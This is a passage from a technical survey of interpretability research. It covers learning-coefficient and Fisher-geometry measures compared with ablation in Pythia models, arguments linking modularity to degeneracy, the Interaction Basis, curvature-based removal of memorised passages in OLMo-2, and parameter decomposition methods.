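where the first term counts only changes to that head, with all other weights at their trained values w*. The covariance gives the response because adding examples of the prediction makes weights with a low ℓ more probable. If those weights also tend to have a low L, the average of L over the draws falls and χ is negative.

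Suppose three draws raise the overall loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If they raise the loss on one prediction by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, its susceptibility is −0.0067. Damage to the head makes this prediction worse, which suggests that the head supports it. If the same draws lower the loss on another prediction by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, its susceptibility is 0.0133. The damage makes this prediction better, so the head probably hinders it. Baker and colleagues call these effects "expression" and "suppression". They subtract each head's average before interpreting the signs.

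They computed susceptibilities in the same small transformer for 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets, then used principal component analysis to find the main patterns of variation. The first pattern was almost the same in every head and separated the starts of words from their ends. It explained 95.34 per cent of the variance in the first layer and 99.14 per cent in the second. The second pattern explained only 1.83 and 0.39 per cent, but it separated the known induction circuit from the other heads. The circuit's heads (the induction heads, the previous-token heads and the current-token head) all had positive weights, and all the others had negative ones. The same held in all four training runs from different random starts. The match was less clear in a third pattern, where three of the five positively weighted heads were known bracket-matching heads.

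The method recovered the induction circuit without using knowledge of which components belonged to it, but researchers needed that knowledge to recognise the circuit in the results. The pattern explains only 0.39 per cent of the variance, so it would be easy to overlook in a model whose circuits nobody had mapped. For single tokens, susceptibilities had very little correlation with the change in loss after ablation. The two measures therefore carry different information, and ablation can't easily confirm susceptibilities for individual predictions.

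Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, applied the method to Pythia-14M. For each of 780,000 tokens in context, they computed a list of susceptibilities, one for each attention head, and they grouped tokens with similar lists into 510 clusters. The clusters often reflected a token's function more than its identity. For example, asterisks used for multiplication and asterisks used for formatting fell into different clusters, while the variable names h, u and y after a multiplication sign fell into the same one.

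They compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features with only a few active at a time. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8 per cent) matched a feature in the larger Pythia-70M. The clusters also stayed together when the researchers recomputed the susceptibilities in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. However, when they ran the clustering from scratch on larger models, they found only 241 to 358 clusters. Gordon and colleagues suggest several causes, including harder sampling and the greater number of patterns that larger models respond to.

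These clusters group predictions, not parts of the network. Two uses of an asterisk may affect the heads differently, but the clusters don't show which heads handle each use or how. In the paper's theory, the clusters come from patterns in the training data that the model has learned to respond to, which also explains why models of different sizes share them. Finding a circuit behind a cluster would still require interventions.

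### A bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues tested the geometry against a circuit they had identified by other means. The task is to close brackets in strings such as ( [ ] ), with four types of bracket. The standard algorithm keeps a stack, a list of the brackets still open. Each opening bracket adds an entry, each closing bracket removes the latest entry, and the latest remaining entry determines which closing bracket is correct.

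When a closing bracket comes next, Pythia-1B gives the correct one the highest probability 59.5 per cent of the time. In 77 per cent of the errors, its top prediction is an opening bracket, which is usually also legal. If only the four closing brackets are compared, the correct one ranks first 86 per cent of the time.

To find the circuit, the researchers ablated all 144 attention heads and MLP layers one at a time. They then restored components to an ablated model until it recovered 80 per cent of the original preference for the correct closing bracket over a wrong one. They used further tests, including interventions on single connections, to assign 26 components to five stages.

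| Stage | Components, with layers numbered from 0 | Job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MLP and all eight heads of layer 0 | Encode the current bracket |
| 2 | MLPs of layers 1–5 and three heads | Update the stack |
| 3 | Five heads in layers 7, 9 and 14 | Read which type of bracket must close |
| 4 | MLP of layer 11 | Turn that type into a closing bracket |
| 5 | MLPs of layers 13–15 | Adjust the final prediction |

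They also fitted directions in the residual stream that represent the stack and removed them from the outputs of the stage 2 components. On new strings, accuracy fell from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent, while removing the same number of random directions left it between 58.4 and 62.6 per cent. The circuit is a good but incomplete description. When 24 components could write only along directions for the token, stack, position and answer, the model kept 76 per cent of its preference for the correct bracket.

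### How closely geometry follows ablation

Ji and colleagues then compared geometry with ablation for all 144 components at all 154 public checkpoints. The two should agree because a component's weights affect the prediction only through its output. When the later layers become more sensitive to that output, both the curvature for the component's weights and the effect of ablating it should increase.

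The three geometric measures are all based on the Fisher information matrix. The Fisher trace adds up the curvatures in all directions of a component's weights. It measures how much the predictions change, on average, when all those weights move slightly at random. The count of constrained directions is the soft count from the quadratic formula, at τr² = 10⁶. The gain Fisher is the curvature for a single change, scaling the component's whole output up or down.

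At the last checkpoint, the estimated learning coefficients ranked the components similarly to ablation (rank correlation 0.64). But at the settings used, they ranked the components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did (correlation 0.997), so the comparison tests ordinary curvature more than anything specific to singular learning theory.

A harder test is whether a component's geometry and ablation effect change at the same times during training. The table gives median partial rank correlations between their changes from one checkpoint to the next, controlling for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. The correlations for the count and the gain Fisher also control for the Fisher trace. The last column pairs each component's geometry with the median ablation effect of all components instead of its own.

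| Measure | All 144 components | 26 circuit components | Other 118 | Against the median ablation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.12 |

The correlation for the Fisher trace was positive in 97 per cent of components, and it was 0.55 when the researchers repeated the measurement on new strings for 33 components. But the trace follows the median effect almost as well as it follows the component's own effect, so most of the agreement comes from a trend that the whole model shares. The Fisher traces of all the components fell during training, by a median factor of 9.4, and rose again late. The correlation is also nearly as high outside the circuit as inside it. The trace could therefore help to show when the model is changing, but it is of little help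 in identifying which component is responsible.

Changes in a component's Fisher trace come largely from other parts of the model. To separate the causes, the researchers built hybrid models that combined weights from an earlier and a later checkpoint. The component's own weights accounted for 21 per cent of the change in its trace. Earlier parts of the model, which supply its input, accounted for 35 per cent, and the parts that use its output accounted for most of the rest.

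The count of constrained directions is more specific to each component, but it largely fails to single out the components that matter most here. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component becomes more important by acting more strongly along directions that are already constrained. In their simplest example, a model predicts a normal distribution with mean sθ and variance 1, where the trained value of θ is 1. The learning coefficient is 1/2 for any positive s. But setting θ to zero changes the prediction by a KL divergence of s²/2, which is 0.5 when s = 1 and 50 when s = 10. Even an exact count of constrained directions wouldn't reflect that hundredfold difference.

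The gain Fisher works much better because measuring it is much like doing a small ablation. Scaling an output by 1 + g changes the predictions by roughly g²/2 times the gain Fisher, and g = −1 removes the output. The match is close even though the researchers measured this curvature with changes of at most 0.25%, and full removal could have had quite different effects. But the gain Fisher describes only one direction for each component, so it doesn't count free directions. When the researchers also controlled for it, the correlation between changes in the Fisher trace and changes in ablation effects fell to 0.07.

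### Eight heads that cover for one another

The heads of layer 0 are hard to assess with any method that examines one component at a time. At step 32,000, ablating all eight together reduced the model's preference for the correct closing bracket by 2.80, while the reductions from ablating each separately added up to only 0.078. Some heads helped and others hurt, but even the absolute values of their separate effects added up to only 0.462. The redundancy had mostly gone by the last checkpoint, where ablating all eight together had an effect of 1.56 and the separate effects added up to 1.33.

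Changes in the summed Fisher traces of the eight heads had a correlation of 0.71 with changes in the sum of their separate ablation effects, but only 0.03 with changes in the effect of ablating them together. Measuring geometry one head at a time therefore misses the joint effect, as ablating one head at a time does.

Measuring the heads together could in principle solve this problem. Suppose a model computes a + b − ab, with both weights trained to 1, so its output is 1. Setting either weight to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero makes it 0. If the weights move by u and v, the squared error is u²v², the cross-shaped loss from the previous section. Each weight has a coefficient of 0 when the other is fixed at 1, but the two together have a coefficient of 1/2, so only the joint measurement reveals the constraint.

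In Pythia-1B the joint measurement gave a weaker signal. When the loss is quadratic, the joint estimate for a group can't exceed the sum of the separate estimates, and it is lower when the components constrain some of the same features of the output. At the last checkpoint the joint estimate for the eight heads was 3.90, against a sum of 4.14, a shortfall of 5.8 per cent. At step 32,000, when ablation showed much more redundancy, the shortfall was only 2.1 per cent, which could be mostly sampling error. Because the shortfall was larger when the heads were less redundant, it doesn't look like a reliable measure of how well they can replace one another. However, the ablation test and the joint measurement used different strings and different measures of damage, and the joint estimate was made at only three checkpoints.

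### Ordinary text and the choice of units

At the last checkpoint, the rank correlation between learning-coefficient estimates and ablation effects was 0.64 on the artificial strings but 0.16 on ordinary text containing brackets. For attention heads alone, the correlation on ordinary text was −0.18. The ordinary text had only 177 closing brackets, compared with 5,493 in the artificial strings, and Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit on such text. The circuit may also matter less on ordinary text, where removing the directions that write the answer lowered accuracy by only about 7 percentage points, compared with 26 on the artificial strings. The size of the ablation doesn't explain the weaker correlation, which was still 0.19 when outputs were scaled down by 1 per cent.

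The units in which weights move make a large difference to the correlation. When the researchers used steps of the same absolute size for every weight, instead of scaling them to each weight matrix, the correlation was 0.86 on the artificial strings and 0.56 on ordinary text. The typical step size also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the units. But a result that changes this much with the choice of units can't be a fact about the circuit alone. The gain Fisher has an advantage here because it stays the same when a symmetry changes a head's value and output matrices but not what the head computes.

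### What geometry adds to curvature and ablation

For single components in Pythia-1B, curvature accounted for nearly all of the estimate. Changes in the remaining fourth-order term had a correlation of −0.07 with changes in ablation effects, and Ji and colleagues conclude that this term reflects a trend shared across the model rather than a component's role. The term was more closely related to the results of the SGLD chains that had strayed too far from the trained weights.

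Wang and colleagues had more reason to prefer the learning coefficient. They report that it consistently outperformed measures based on the Hessian in their small transformer, although the trace of the Hessian also picked out some of the same stages and separated the clusters of heads. The two studies used different models and sampling methods, so the failure of the chains in Pythia-1B doesn't show that the chains in the small transformer also went too far, but it makes the same check worth running there.

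According to Ji and colleagues, the main benefit of geometry over ablation is that it can measure a component's role without a replacement value. Setting the outputs of the eight layer 0 heads to zero reduced the preference for the correct bracket by 1.78, but replacing them with their average at each position reduced it by only 0.14. The gain Fisher still partly depends on the choice of replacement value, because scaling an output down moves it towards zero rather than towards its average. The count of constrained directions doesn't depend on that choice, but it does depend on the units, the temperature and the size of the region.

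Another possible benefit is automation, since researchers can repeat geometric measurements for every component and checkpoint without knowing the circuit. But the same study also repeated ablations this way. Finding out what the components compute required human judgement, and the study accepts that geometry alone can't reveal this.

Pairs of components gave some evidence that geometry beyond the Fisher matrix can be specific to a circuit. The researchers scaled the outputs of two components together and measured the part of the response that neither could produce alone. They then compared this with the extra effect of ablating both, after removing what a linear model of the two outputs would predict. On three independent sets of strings, the median partial correlation over training was between 0.14 and 0.16 for 43 circuit pairs and about 0.05 for 43 matched control pairs. The association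 is weak, but it is about three times as strong for circuit pairs as for controls, whereas the Fisher trace hardly distinguished circuit components from the rest.

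## Does modularity create degeneracy, and can degeneracy reveal modules?

The tests in Pythia-1B compared parts that the architecture defines, such as attention heads, but a network's learned computation may divide into different parts. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest looking for modules, which are groups of internal variables that interact strongly with one another and weakly with the rest. They argue that modular networks have more free directions than non-modular ones, other things equal. If training favours networks with more free directions, as singular learning theory predicts, it should also favour modular ones. The argument also leads to a method of searching for modules.

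### Why separate modules should have more free directions

Suppose a network consists of two modules side by side. M₁ turns one part of the input into one output, M₂ turns another part into another output, and neither reads anything from the other. If the weights between them stay at zero, the behavioural loss is

L_B = L₁(θ₁) + L₂(θ₂),

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights inside M₁ and M₂. The two terms share no weights, so their learning coefficients add, and the network has all the free directions of both modules. Unlike in the cross-shaped loss u²v², moving along a free direction in M₁ can't block one in M₂.

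Now suppose M₁ contains two units, P and Q, that are on for every training example. Each has four incoming weights and no bias, and M₁'s output depends only on P + Q. The Jacobians for the two units' weights are then dependent, which gives four free directions. In each one, we raise one of P's weights and lower the matching weight in Q by the same amount, which leaves M₁'s output unchanged. If M₂ starts to receive P as input, each of these changes alters that input, so all four directions are lost, provided that the other weights stay fixed.

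Bushnaq and colleagues describe this loss of freedom with a constrained loss for M₁:

L₁,C = L₁(θ₁) + (1/n) Σᵢ Σ_x [vᵢ(x; θ₁) − vᵢ(x; θ₁*)]²,

where v₁, v₂ and so on are the variables that M₂ reads, θ₁* holds the trained weights and x runs over the n training examples. This loss is zero only if M₁ preserves its own output and every variable it passes on. Each extra variable adds a constraint, so the learning coefficient can rise but not fall. With the weights between the modules fixed, Bushnaq and colleagues take the effective parameter count of the whole network to be twice the sum of the coefficients of L₁,C and L₂. It follows that passing fewer variables between modules tends to lower the count.

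Strictly, this sum is an upper limit, because M₂ can sometimes compensate for a change in its input. If M₁ computes v = w₁x and M₂ outputs w₂v, doubling w₁ and halving w₂ leaves the output unchanged. The constrained loss rules out this rescaling, so the sum counts two effective parameters when there is only one.

### What the argument leaves out

The biggest gap in the argument is that it holds the weights between modules fixed. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that changing these weights could create more free directions, and that they have not worked out how these would affect the total.

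In the example, M₂ reads P with weight 1 and Q with weight 0. If these two weights can also vary, two of the four lost directions become free again. For instance, we can transfer half of P's incoming weights to Q and double the weight with which M₂ reads P. In the network with separate modules, both connecting weights must stay at zero and add no free directions, so the advantage of separation shrinks from four free directions to two. If M₁'s output were the sum of four such units instead of two, the advantage would disappear, because both networks would have 12 free directions.

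The argument could also fail if low-loss modular solutions don't exist, or if non-modular ones are far more numerous. Bushnaq and colleagues add that modularity might raise the effective parameter count for some other reason, although they know of no compelling one. Duplicated work seems a plausible reason. If two outputs depend on the same intermediate result, and computing it takes 10 effective parameters, two fully separate modules need 20, while a network that computes the result once and shares it needs about 10.

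*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) suggests that the answer may also depend on the stage of training. It compares toy models of 1,000 tasks, where the modular model gives each task its own parameter and the non-modular one spreads every task over all the parameters. The non-modular model had a lower loss early in training because it put most of its resources into the most common tasks, but the modular model did better later because it had learned the rarer tasks as well. But the researchers imposed the modular structure, so the comparison doesn't show that training would produce it.

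There is some evidence that ordinary training produces modules. Bushnaq and colleagues cite Filan and colleagues (2021), who found that the weights of trained vision networks were more modular than those of comparable random networks. This fits the prediction but doesn't show that degeneracy is the cause.

### How connection strengths add up

So far, M₂ has either read a variable or not, but real connections vary in strength. If M₂ reads a variable v with weight w, changing v by Δ raises the loss by roughly w²Δ². To keep the rise below a tolerance ε, Δ must stay below √ε/w.

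If v could otherwise vary by about 1, a connection weaker than √ε has almost no effect. A stronger one shrinks the permitted range of v by a factor of w/√ε. When several connections act independently, these factors multiply, so their logarithms add:

total constraint = Σᵢ log(wᵢ/√ε).

When ε = 10⁻⁴, √ε is 0.01, so a connection of strength 1 shrinks the permitted range by a factor of 100, and one of strength 0.1 shrinks it by a factor of 10. Two connections of strength 0.1 shrink it by 10 × 10 = 100, so together they constrain the network as much as one connection of strength 1. Adding the strengths would give 0.2, and adding their squares would give 0.02, so either method would make the pair look much weaker than the single connection.

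The comparison depends on the tolerance, as the combined reduction factors show:

| Tolerance ε | √ε | One connection of strength 1 | Two connections of strength 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.01 | 100 | 100 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Bushnaq and colleagues express the rule as the number of degrees of freedom that a connection removes. If a connection of strength 1 removes γ̃, then a connection of strength w, between √ε and 1, removes

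γ = γ̃ · (1 − 2 log w / log ε),

which is half of γ̃ for w = 0.1 and ε = 10⁻⁴. They assume that all connections would remove about the same number at full strength and that the constraints are independent. Because real constraints rarely are, they offer the rule only as a rough starting point.

The rule also doesn't quite match their definition of the effective parameter count, which is based on how fast the low-loss volume changes with ε. For any fixed w above √ε, the permitted range √ε/w is proportional to √ε, so by that definition a connection with w = 0.1 counts as much as one with w = 1. The factor of one half appears only if w scales as a power of ε. It is safer to read the rule as a measure of how much low-loss volume a connection removes.

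The proposed way to search for modules is to draw the network as a graph, with variables as nodes and interactions as edges, and divide it to minimize the sum of log(strength/√ε) over the edges between modules. A single module containing everything would make this sum zero, so a practical search also needs some reward for splitting the graph. The result depends on which variables are used as nodes, and some candidates, such as individual coordinates of the residual stream, have no special meaning.

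### The Interaction Basis

Choosing variables that remove some of the network's freedom can also reduce the number of interactions. In the earlier example with f₃ = f₁ + f₂, each of the five units in the next layer has one free direction, along which it can shift its weight on f₃ to f₁ and f₂. This removes one connection per unit, or five in total. Bushnaq and colleagues prove that a similar reduction is possible for synchronised units. Their construction relies on exact relations, so they propose a more practical method, the Interaction Basis, for real networks.

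A basis here is a set of coordinates for a layer's activations. The method starts from the Hessian of the behavioural loss, which averages products of activations and Jacobian entries over the training data. It makes two simplifying assumptions: that the activations and Jacobians can be averaged separately, and that each direction of low curvature lies mostly within one layer. For two weights W_ij and W_i′j′ in the same layer, this gives, up to a constant factor,

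H_ij,i′j′ ≈ G_jj′ · K_ii′.

G and K are Gram matrices, which hold the average product of every pair of variables. The variables are the layer's activations for G and the Jacobian entries of the next layer's inputs for K. Martens and Grosse tested both assumptions in small networks and used them to approximate the Hessian with less computation, but Bushnaq and colleagues call them strong assumptions.

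In this approximation, zero curvature comes only from dependent activations or dependent Jacobians. The method removes both kinds of dependence in two steps:

1. Rotate the activations to their principal components, drop any component that is always zero, and rescale the others to the same average size.
2. Rotate again so that the coordinates' first-order effects on the output are uncorrelated over the data. Drop any coordinate that has no effect, and scale the others by the size of their effect.

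The second rotation preserves the result of the first step, because coordinates that are uncorrelated and equal in size remain so under any rotation. Suppose a layer has three activations with f₃ = f₁ + f₂, and the output depends only on f₁ − f₂. The first step reduces three coordinates to two, and the second leaves one, proportional to f₁ − f₂.

In a deep linear network, each of the resulting coordinates affects only one coordinate in the next layer, so the interactions are as sparse as possible. No proof of this exists for non-linear networks.

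The basis keeps the same coordinates, apart from their signs, under any invertible linear change to a layer's activations, provided the weights that read them undergo the inverse change. Coordinates with equally large effects can also rotate into one another. The basis therefore removes the arbitrary choices from reordering or rescaling units and from rotating the residual stream. It also removes the freedom that linearly dependent activations and Jacobians create.

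Mixing synchronised units doesn't change the basis's coordinates, but the method doesn't detect or exploit the fact that these units switch together. It also can't remove non-linear freedom. For example, when opposite bias shifts in successive ReLU layers cancel, the first layer's activations can change in a way that no linear map can undo, and the coordinates may change too.

### Tests on small networks and language models

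Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tested a version based on each coordinate's effect on the next layer instead of the final output. It takes less compute and gave similar results. The researchers measured the interactions between coordinates, which they call features, in adjacent layers. They then ablated as many interactions as possible, weakest first, while keeping the performance loss within a set limit, and compared the results with those for ordinary principal components.

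The first test used five small transformers that add two numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. Such networks typically represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies. Between the attention and MLP layers, about 14 principal components across the five networks seemed to have no effect on later layers, compared with three features in the new basis. To keep 99.9 per cent accuracy, the new basis needed fewer interactions than the principal components did across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the MLP layer in only three.

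The features were not clearly easier to interpret in the new basis. There, 74 of the leading features were almost pure waves, compared with 68 principal components, but the whole difference came from one network.

The researchers searched for modules with a standard clustering algorithm applied to logarithmic interaction strengths. The algorithm favors groups with more internal connection strength than expected by chance. In one hand-picked network, with a specially tuned setting, the modules mostly separated the main frequencies. Results for the other networks were less clear, and the researchers concluded that the search was unreliable.

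The second test gave better results. It used five networks, each with two hidden layers of 60 ReLU units, that classified CIFAR-10 images with about 47 per cent accuracy. In every layer of every network, fewer interactions were needed with the new basis than with principal components. In one network, 25 interactions between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original, although two layers of 60 units can have up to 3,600.

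In each layer, the new basis also had one direction that was almost solely responsible for telling animals from vehicles. In the final layer, this direction alone scored 0.932, compared with 0.946 for the whole network, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Principal components spread the distinction over several directions.

The animal–vehicle label explained only 54 per cent of the variation along this direction, so the direction might also have carried other information. To test this, the researchers replaced each image's value along the direction with the average for its correct category. Accuracy rose from 47.6 to 54.6 per cent. Some improvement was likely, because the replacement told the network whether the image showed an animal or a vehicle, but removing other important information would have tended to lower accuracy.

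The method was much less useful in two language models, GPT-2 small and TinyStories-1M, which has about a million parameters and was trained on simple stories. In GPT-2 small, the first four features tracked a token's position in the text, but so did the first principal components. A random selection of other features was no easier to interpret than principal components.

In both bases, the researchers could ablate 80 to 95 per cent of the interactions in GPT-2 small's attention and MLP layers before the loss rose by 0.1, which they call a relatively large increase. The new basis allowed slightly more ablation, but the results were noisy. If two layers have 768 features each, 5 per cent of the possible interactions between them is about 29,000, too many to read as a simple diagram. In TinyStories-1M, the new basis had sparser interactions in all the attention and MLP layers. The researchers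 found no evidence of modules in either model.

Too little data may explain part of the difference between the two models. The second step of the method used 500 sequences for GPT-2 small and 50,000 for TinyStories-1M. But the researchers did not expect more data to help enough. They wrote that even being able to ablate 90 per cent of the interactions, instead of 80, would not make finer analysis of GPT-2 small possible.

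### Is the theory wrong, or only the method?

These experiments tested whether one choice of coordinates reveals modules, and for language models it did not. They didn't measure a learning coefficient, so they can't show whether modular networks are more degenerate.

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues suspect the problem was their assumption that a layer has no more features than dimensions. Language models may represent many more features than dimensions, with only a few active at a time, which is called superposition. If a layer of width 768 holds 5,000 features, there aren't enough coordinates for each feature to have its own. The clustering could then fail even in a model with clear modules.

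The module search was also unreliable in the modular addition networks, where superposition is a less convincing explanation because the networks use only a few frequencies. The search itself is therefore probably partly at fault. Counting the variables that connect two modules would follow the theory more closely, but this takes a lot of computation, so the search used a score based on individual interactions instead.

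Averaging over all the data could also hide modules. A language model may use one group of weights for code and another for French. Neither group is free over the whole dataset, although each may be free on the inputs that don't use it. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) looks for weight directions that the network needs on some inputs but not on others.

The failure in language models is still evidence that removing linear redundancy isn't enough to expose their structure. It is weaker evidence against the claim that modularity creates degeneracy, because a defender of that claim can always attribute the failure to the choice of coordinates. A better test would compare the learning coefficients of networks whose modularity is already known.

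### Do modular networks have lower learning coefficients?

Ideally, researchers would train modular and non-modular networks to the same loss on the same task and compare their learning coefficients. The experiments so far are less direct. Cullen and colleagues derived exact coefficients for networks that do modular arithmetic, but compared different training regimes rather than degrees of modularity. LOGML, a summer school on geometry and machine learning, has proposed a project on learning coefficients and emergent modularity. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) assumes modularity as a precondition for splitting a network into functional units.

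In the closest test, *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a one-layer transformer with two attention heads to sort lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 50. Early in training, both heads handled overlapping ranges of numbers. Later, each head handled different numbers, and the estimated learning coefficient fell while the loss improved. The same happened without weight decay, though the division was less clean, so weight decay can't be the whole explanation.

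This fits the idea that parts which overlap less leave the network more freedom, but other results from the same study weaken the support:

- A model with a single head, which had no work to divide, also showed a slight fall in its coefficient.
- In a model with four heads, one head eventually took over the whole range, with two others making small adjustments. The coefficient fell slightly then too, although the heads had become less separate.
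- When neighbouring numbers in the lists were closer together, one head copied numbers from the whole range and the other partly counteracted it. The final coefficient was considerably lower than in the model whose heads divided the range.

The last comparison uses different training data, so it can't separate the effect of the heads' organisation from that of an easier task. Urdshals and Urdshals interpret the falls as simplification, which is broader than modularity. A network that relies almost entirely on one head may be simple without having separate modules. They tried only three random starts for the main model, and they compared estimates between stages of training without treating the absolute values as reliable.

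An older experiment shows that parallel circuits don't always add to the learning coefficient as separate modules should. Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023), in *Investigating the Learning Coefficient of Modular Addition*, found that networks trained on the same task had learned between four and seven parallel circuits, each based on a different frequency. The networks' estimated coefficients were all within about 10 per cent of one another. If the circuits' coefficients added, a network with seven similar circuits would have a coefficient 75 per cent higher than a network with four.

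Panickssery and Vaintrob suggest that this is because the circuits are redundant. If any one of them can solve the task, the loss behaves more like a product than a sum, and a product's coefficient doesn't grow with the number of factors. They note that this explanation is incomplete, because several circuits together achieve a much lower loss than it predicts. They also expect the result to hold only for a limited range of weight-decay strengths.

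The additive argument assumes that each module has its own job. When several circuits contribute to the same output, the learning coefficient of the training loss may not reveal how many there are. The behavioural loss might give a different result, since it measures any change in the outputs.

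## Can directions in weight space be matched to separate mechanisms?

Researchers built the Interaction Basis by using curvature averaged over the whole dataset to choose a layer's variables, and then looked for modules among them. The same average can also be used to split the weights directly. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) sorts parts of a language model's weights from high to low curvature and removes the flatter part to see which abilities the model loses.

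### Abilities in the flat part of the weights

For each weight matrix W, they estimated curvature with the approximation behind the Interaction Basis. This approximation uses two matrices of averages, A for the activations that enter W and G for the loss gradients at its outputs. If v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ, and u is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ, then the rank-one matrix uvᵀ is a direction in weight space with approximate curvature λμ. This matrix computes one combination of its inputs, given by v, and outputs the pattern u scaled by the result. W is a weighted sum of these matrices.

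The researchers kept the directions with the highest curvature until these made up a set share of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. If A had eigenvalues 10 and 1 and G had eigenvalues 5 and 0.1, the four curvatures would be the products 50, 5, 1 and 0.1. The first direction would account for 89 per cent of the total, so keeping 60 per cent of the curvature can mean deleting most of the directions.

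They used a threshold of 60 per cent on the gate and up-projection matrices (W_g and W_u in the earlier formula for gated MLPs) of three late MLP layers in OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. They tested the model on training passages it had memorised, meaning that it could recite the next 48 tokens exactly when given a 64-token prompt. They also tested it on historical quotations, for which it had to supply the last eight tokens. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

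| | Unedited | Flat part removed | BalancedSubnet | Small singular values removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training passages recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| Quotations completed exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% | 60.0% | 17.5% |
| Perplexity | 19.04 | 22.84 | 23.59 | 22.49 |

BalancedSubnet, an earlier method, learns which individual weights to switch off so that a model forgets a given set of passages. It left most of the quotations intact because they were not in that set. Removing the flat part needs no such set, although the researchers did use memorised passages to choose which layers to edit. However, the last column shows that removing the small singular values worked about as well in this model. This weakens the case for using curvature, because singular values are computed from the weight matrix alone, without the loss.

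The edit affected other abilities to different degrees. The edited model's scores were 95 to 106 per cent of the original on logical reasoning and 93 to 99 per cent on questions that came with the relevant text, but only 74 to 86 per cent on factual questions it had to answer from memory and 66 to 74 per cent on mathematics with a lot of arithmetic. In one word problem, it worked out flock sizes of 20, 80 and 160 sheep as before, but gave their total as 220 instead of 260. Accuracy on common types of fact, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed, while accuracy on the rarest, such as a company's chief executive, fell by 78 per cent.

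Moving the weights along these directions therefore barely changes the average loss, but it can still change the loss on individual examples. Merullo and colleagues explain that the loss on a single memorised example is sharply curved, but in a different direction for each example. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 on every example, and another has a curvature of 100 on one example in a thousand and 0 on the rest. Their averages are 1 and 0.1, so the second is ten times flatter on average, even though one example depends on it far more. The researchers write that such directions largely cancel in the average, but "dilute" would be more accurate, since the curvature they use is never negative.

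A test on an image classifier gives clearer evidence that the flat part holds memorised examples. The researchers trained the classifier with random labels on 10 per cent of its images, and it could learn those labels only by memorising them. Removing the flat part of two layers cut the share of those images given their memorised label from 81.6 to 3.5 per cent, and raised the share given their true label from 10.5 to 66.5 per cent. The classifier had apparently also learned a general way to recognise these images, which the memorised labels had overridden.

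Average curvature doesn't separate one rare mechanism from another. The flat directions in OLMo-2's weights contain recited passages, uncommon facts and something that arithmetic depends on, mixed together. Merullo and colleagues also caution that some of these directions may belong to precise calculation procedures that few inputs use, rather than to memorised answers.

### Directions that only some inputs need

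Changing a network's weights along one direction may leave the output unchanged on one input but change it on another. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* gives the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue, and proposes that a single direction in weight space holds this fact, even if the weights involved lie in several layers. Changing the weights along that direction changes the output when the network uses the fact, but should have no effect on other inputs.

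A small network with two tasks shows how patterns of this kind can separate mechanisms (here, internal parts of the learned algorithm). The network has two inputs, two outputs and no activation function, and its weight matrix W has rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). Each task has one fixed input. In the first, the network maps (1, 1) to (4, 4), and in the second it maps (1, −1) to (2, −2). All four weights contribute to both tasks.

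If the first row changes by (a, b) and the second by (c, d), the behavioural loss is (a + b)² + (c + d)² on the first task and (a − b)² + (c − d)² on the second. If the tasks are equally common, the average is

a² + b² + c² + d²,

which curves equally in every direction. Averaged curvature therefore gives no reason to divide the weights one way rather than another. But the first task alone leaves two directions free, those with b = −a and d = −c, and the second leaves free those with b = a and d = c.

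These patterns suggest splitting W into a matrix with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2) and a matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The first matrix responds to the sum of the inputs and the second to their difference. The difference is zero in the first task, so we can shrink or delete the second matrix there without any effect. We can do the same with the first matrix in the second task. Wang and colleagues' refined learning coefficients also depend on the data, but a researcher has to choose the datasets in advance, whereas the aim here is to discover which inputs belong together.

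This approach can't separate mechanisms that a network always uses together. If every input were (1, 0), which is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1), the network would need both matrices every time.

### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition methods search for such a split automatically. The pieces have to sum to the original weights, and the network should need only a few of them for any given input. Removing any combination of the unneeded pieces, wholly or partly, should not change the output.

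Without the last condition, a method could report mechanisms that the network doesn't have. Let P be the matrix with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2), and suppose the first task also includes the input (2, 2). A decomposition could contain two copies of P and one of −P, which add up to P, and label the first copy as needed on (1, 1) and the second on (2, 2). If we remove everything else, each copy gives the right answer on its own input. But if we also keep the second copy on the input (1, 1), the output doubles from (4, 4) to (8, 8). *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes an extreme version with a separate piece for every training example, which would amount to a lookup table and reveal nothing about how the network works.

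This condition is also stricter than zero curvature. The loss must stay constant as each unneeded piece shrinks from its full size to zero, including when several pieces shrink at once. The two weight directions in the loss u²v² would fail, because moving either weight alone from the origin leaves the loss unchanged but moving both raises it.

#### From gradients to random removal

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in January 2025. It split a network's weights into pieces, each the size of the full set of weights. For every input, the method estimated each piece's importance from gradients, added up the k most important pieces and trained their sum to reproduce the network's output. A penalty also favoured low-rank pieces. The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks with only small errors, but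 for each input it tested only one combination, the k chosen pieces with all the others removed.

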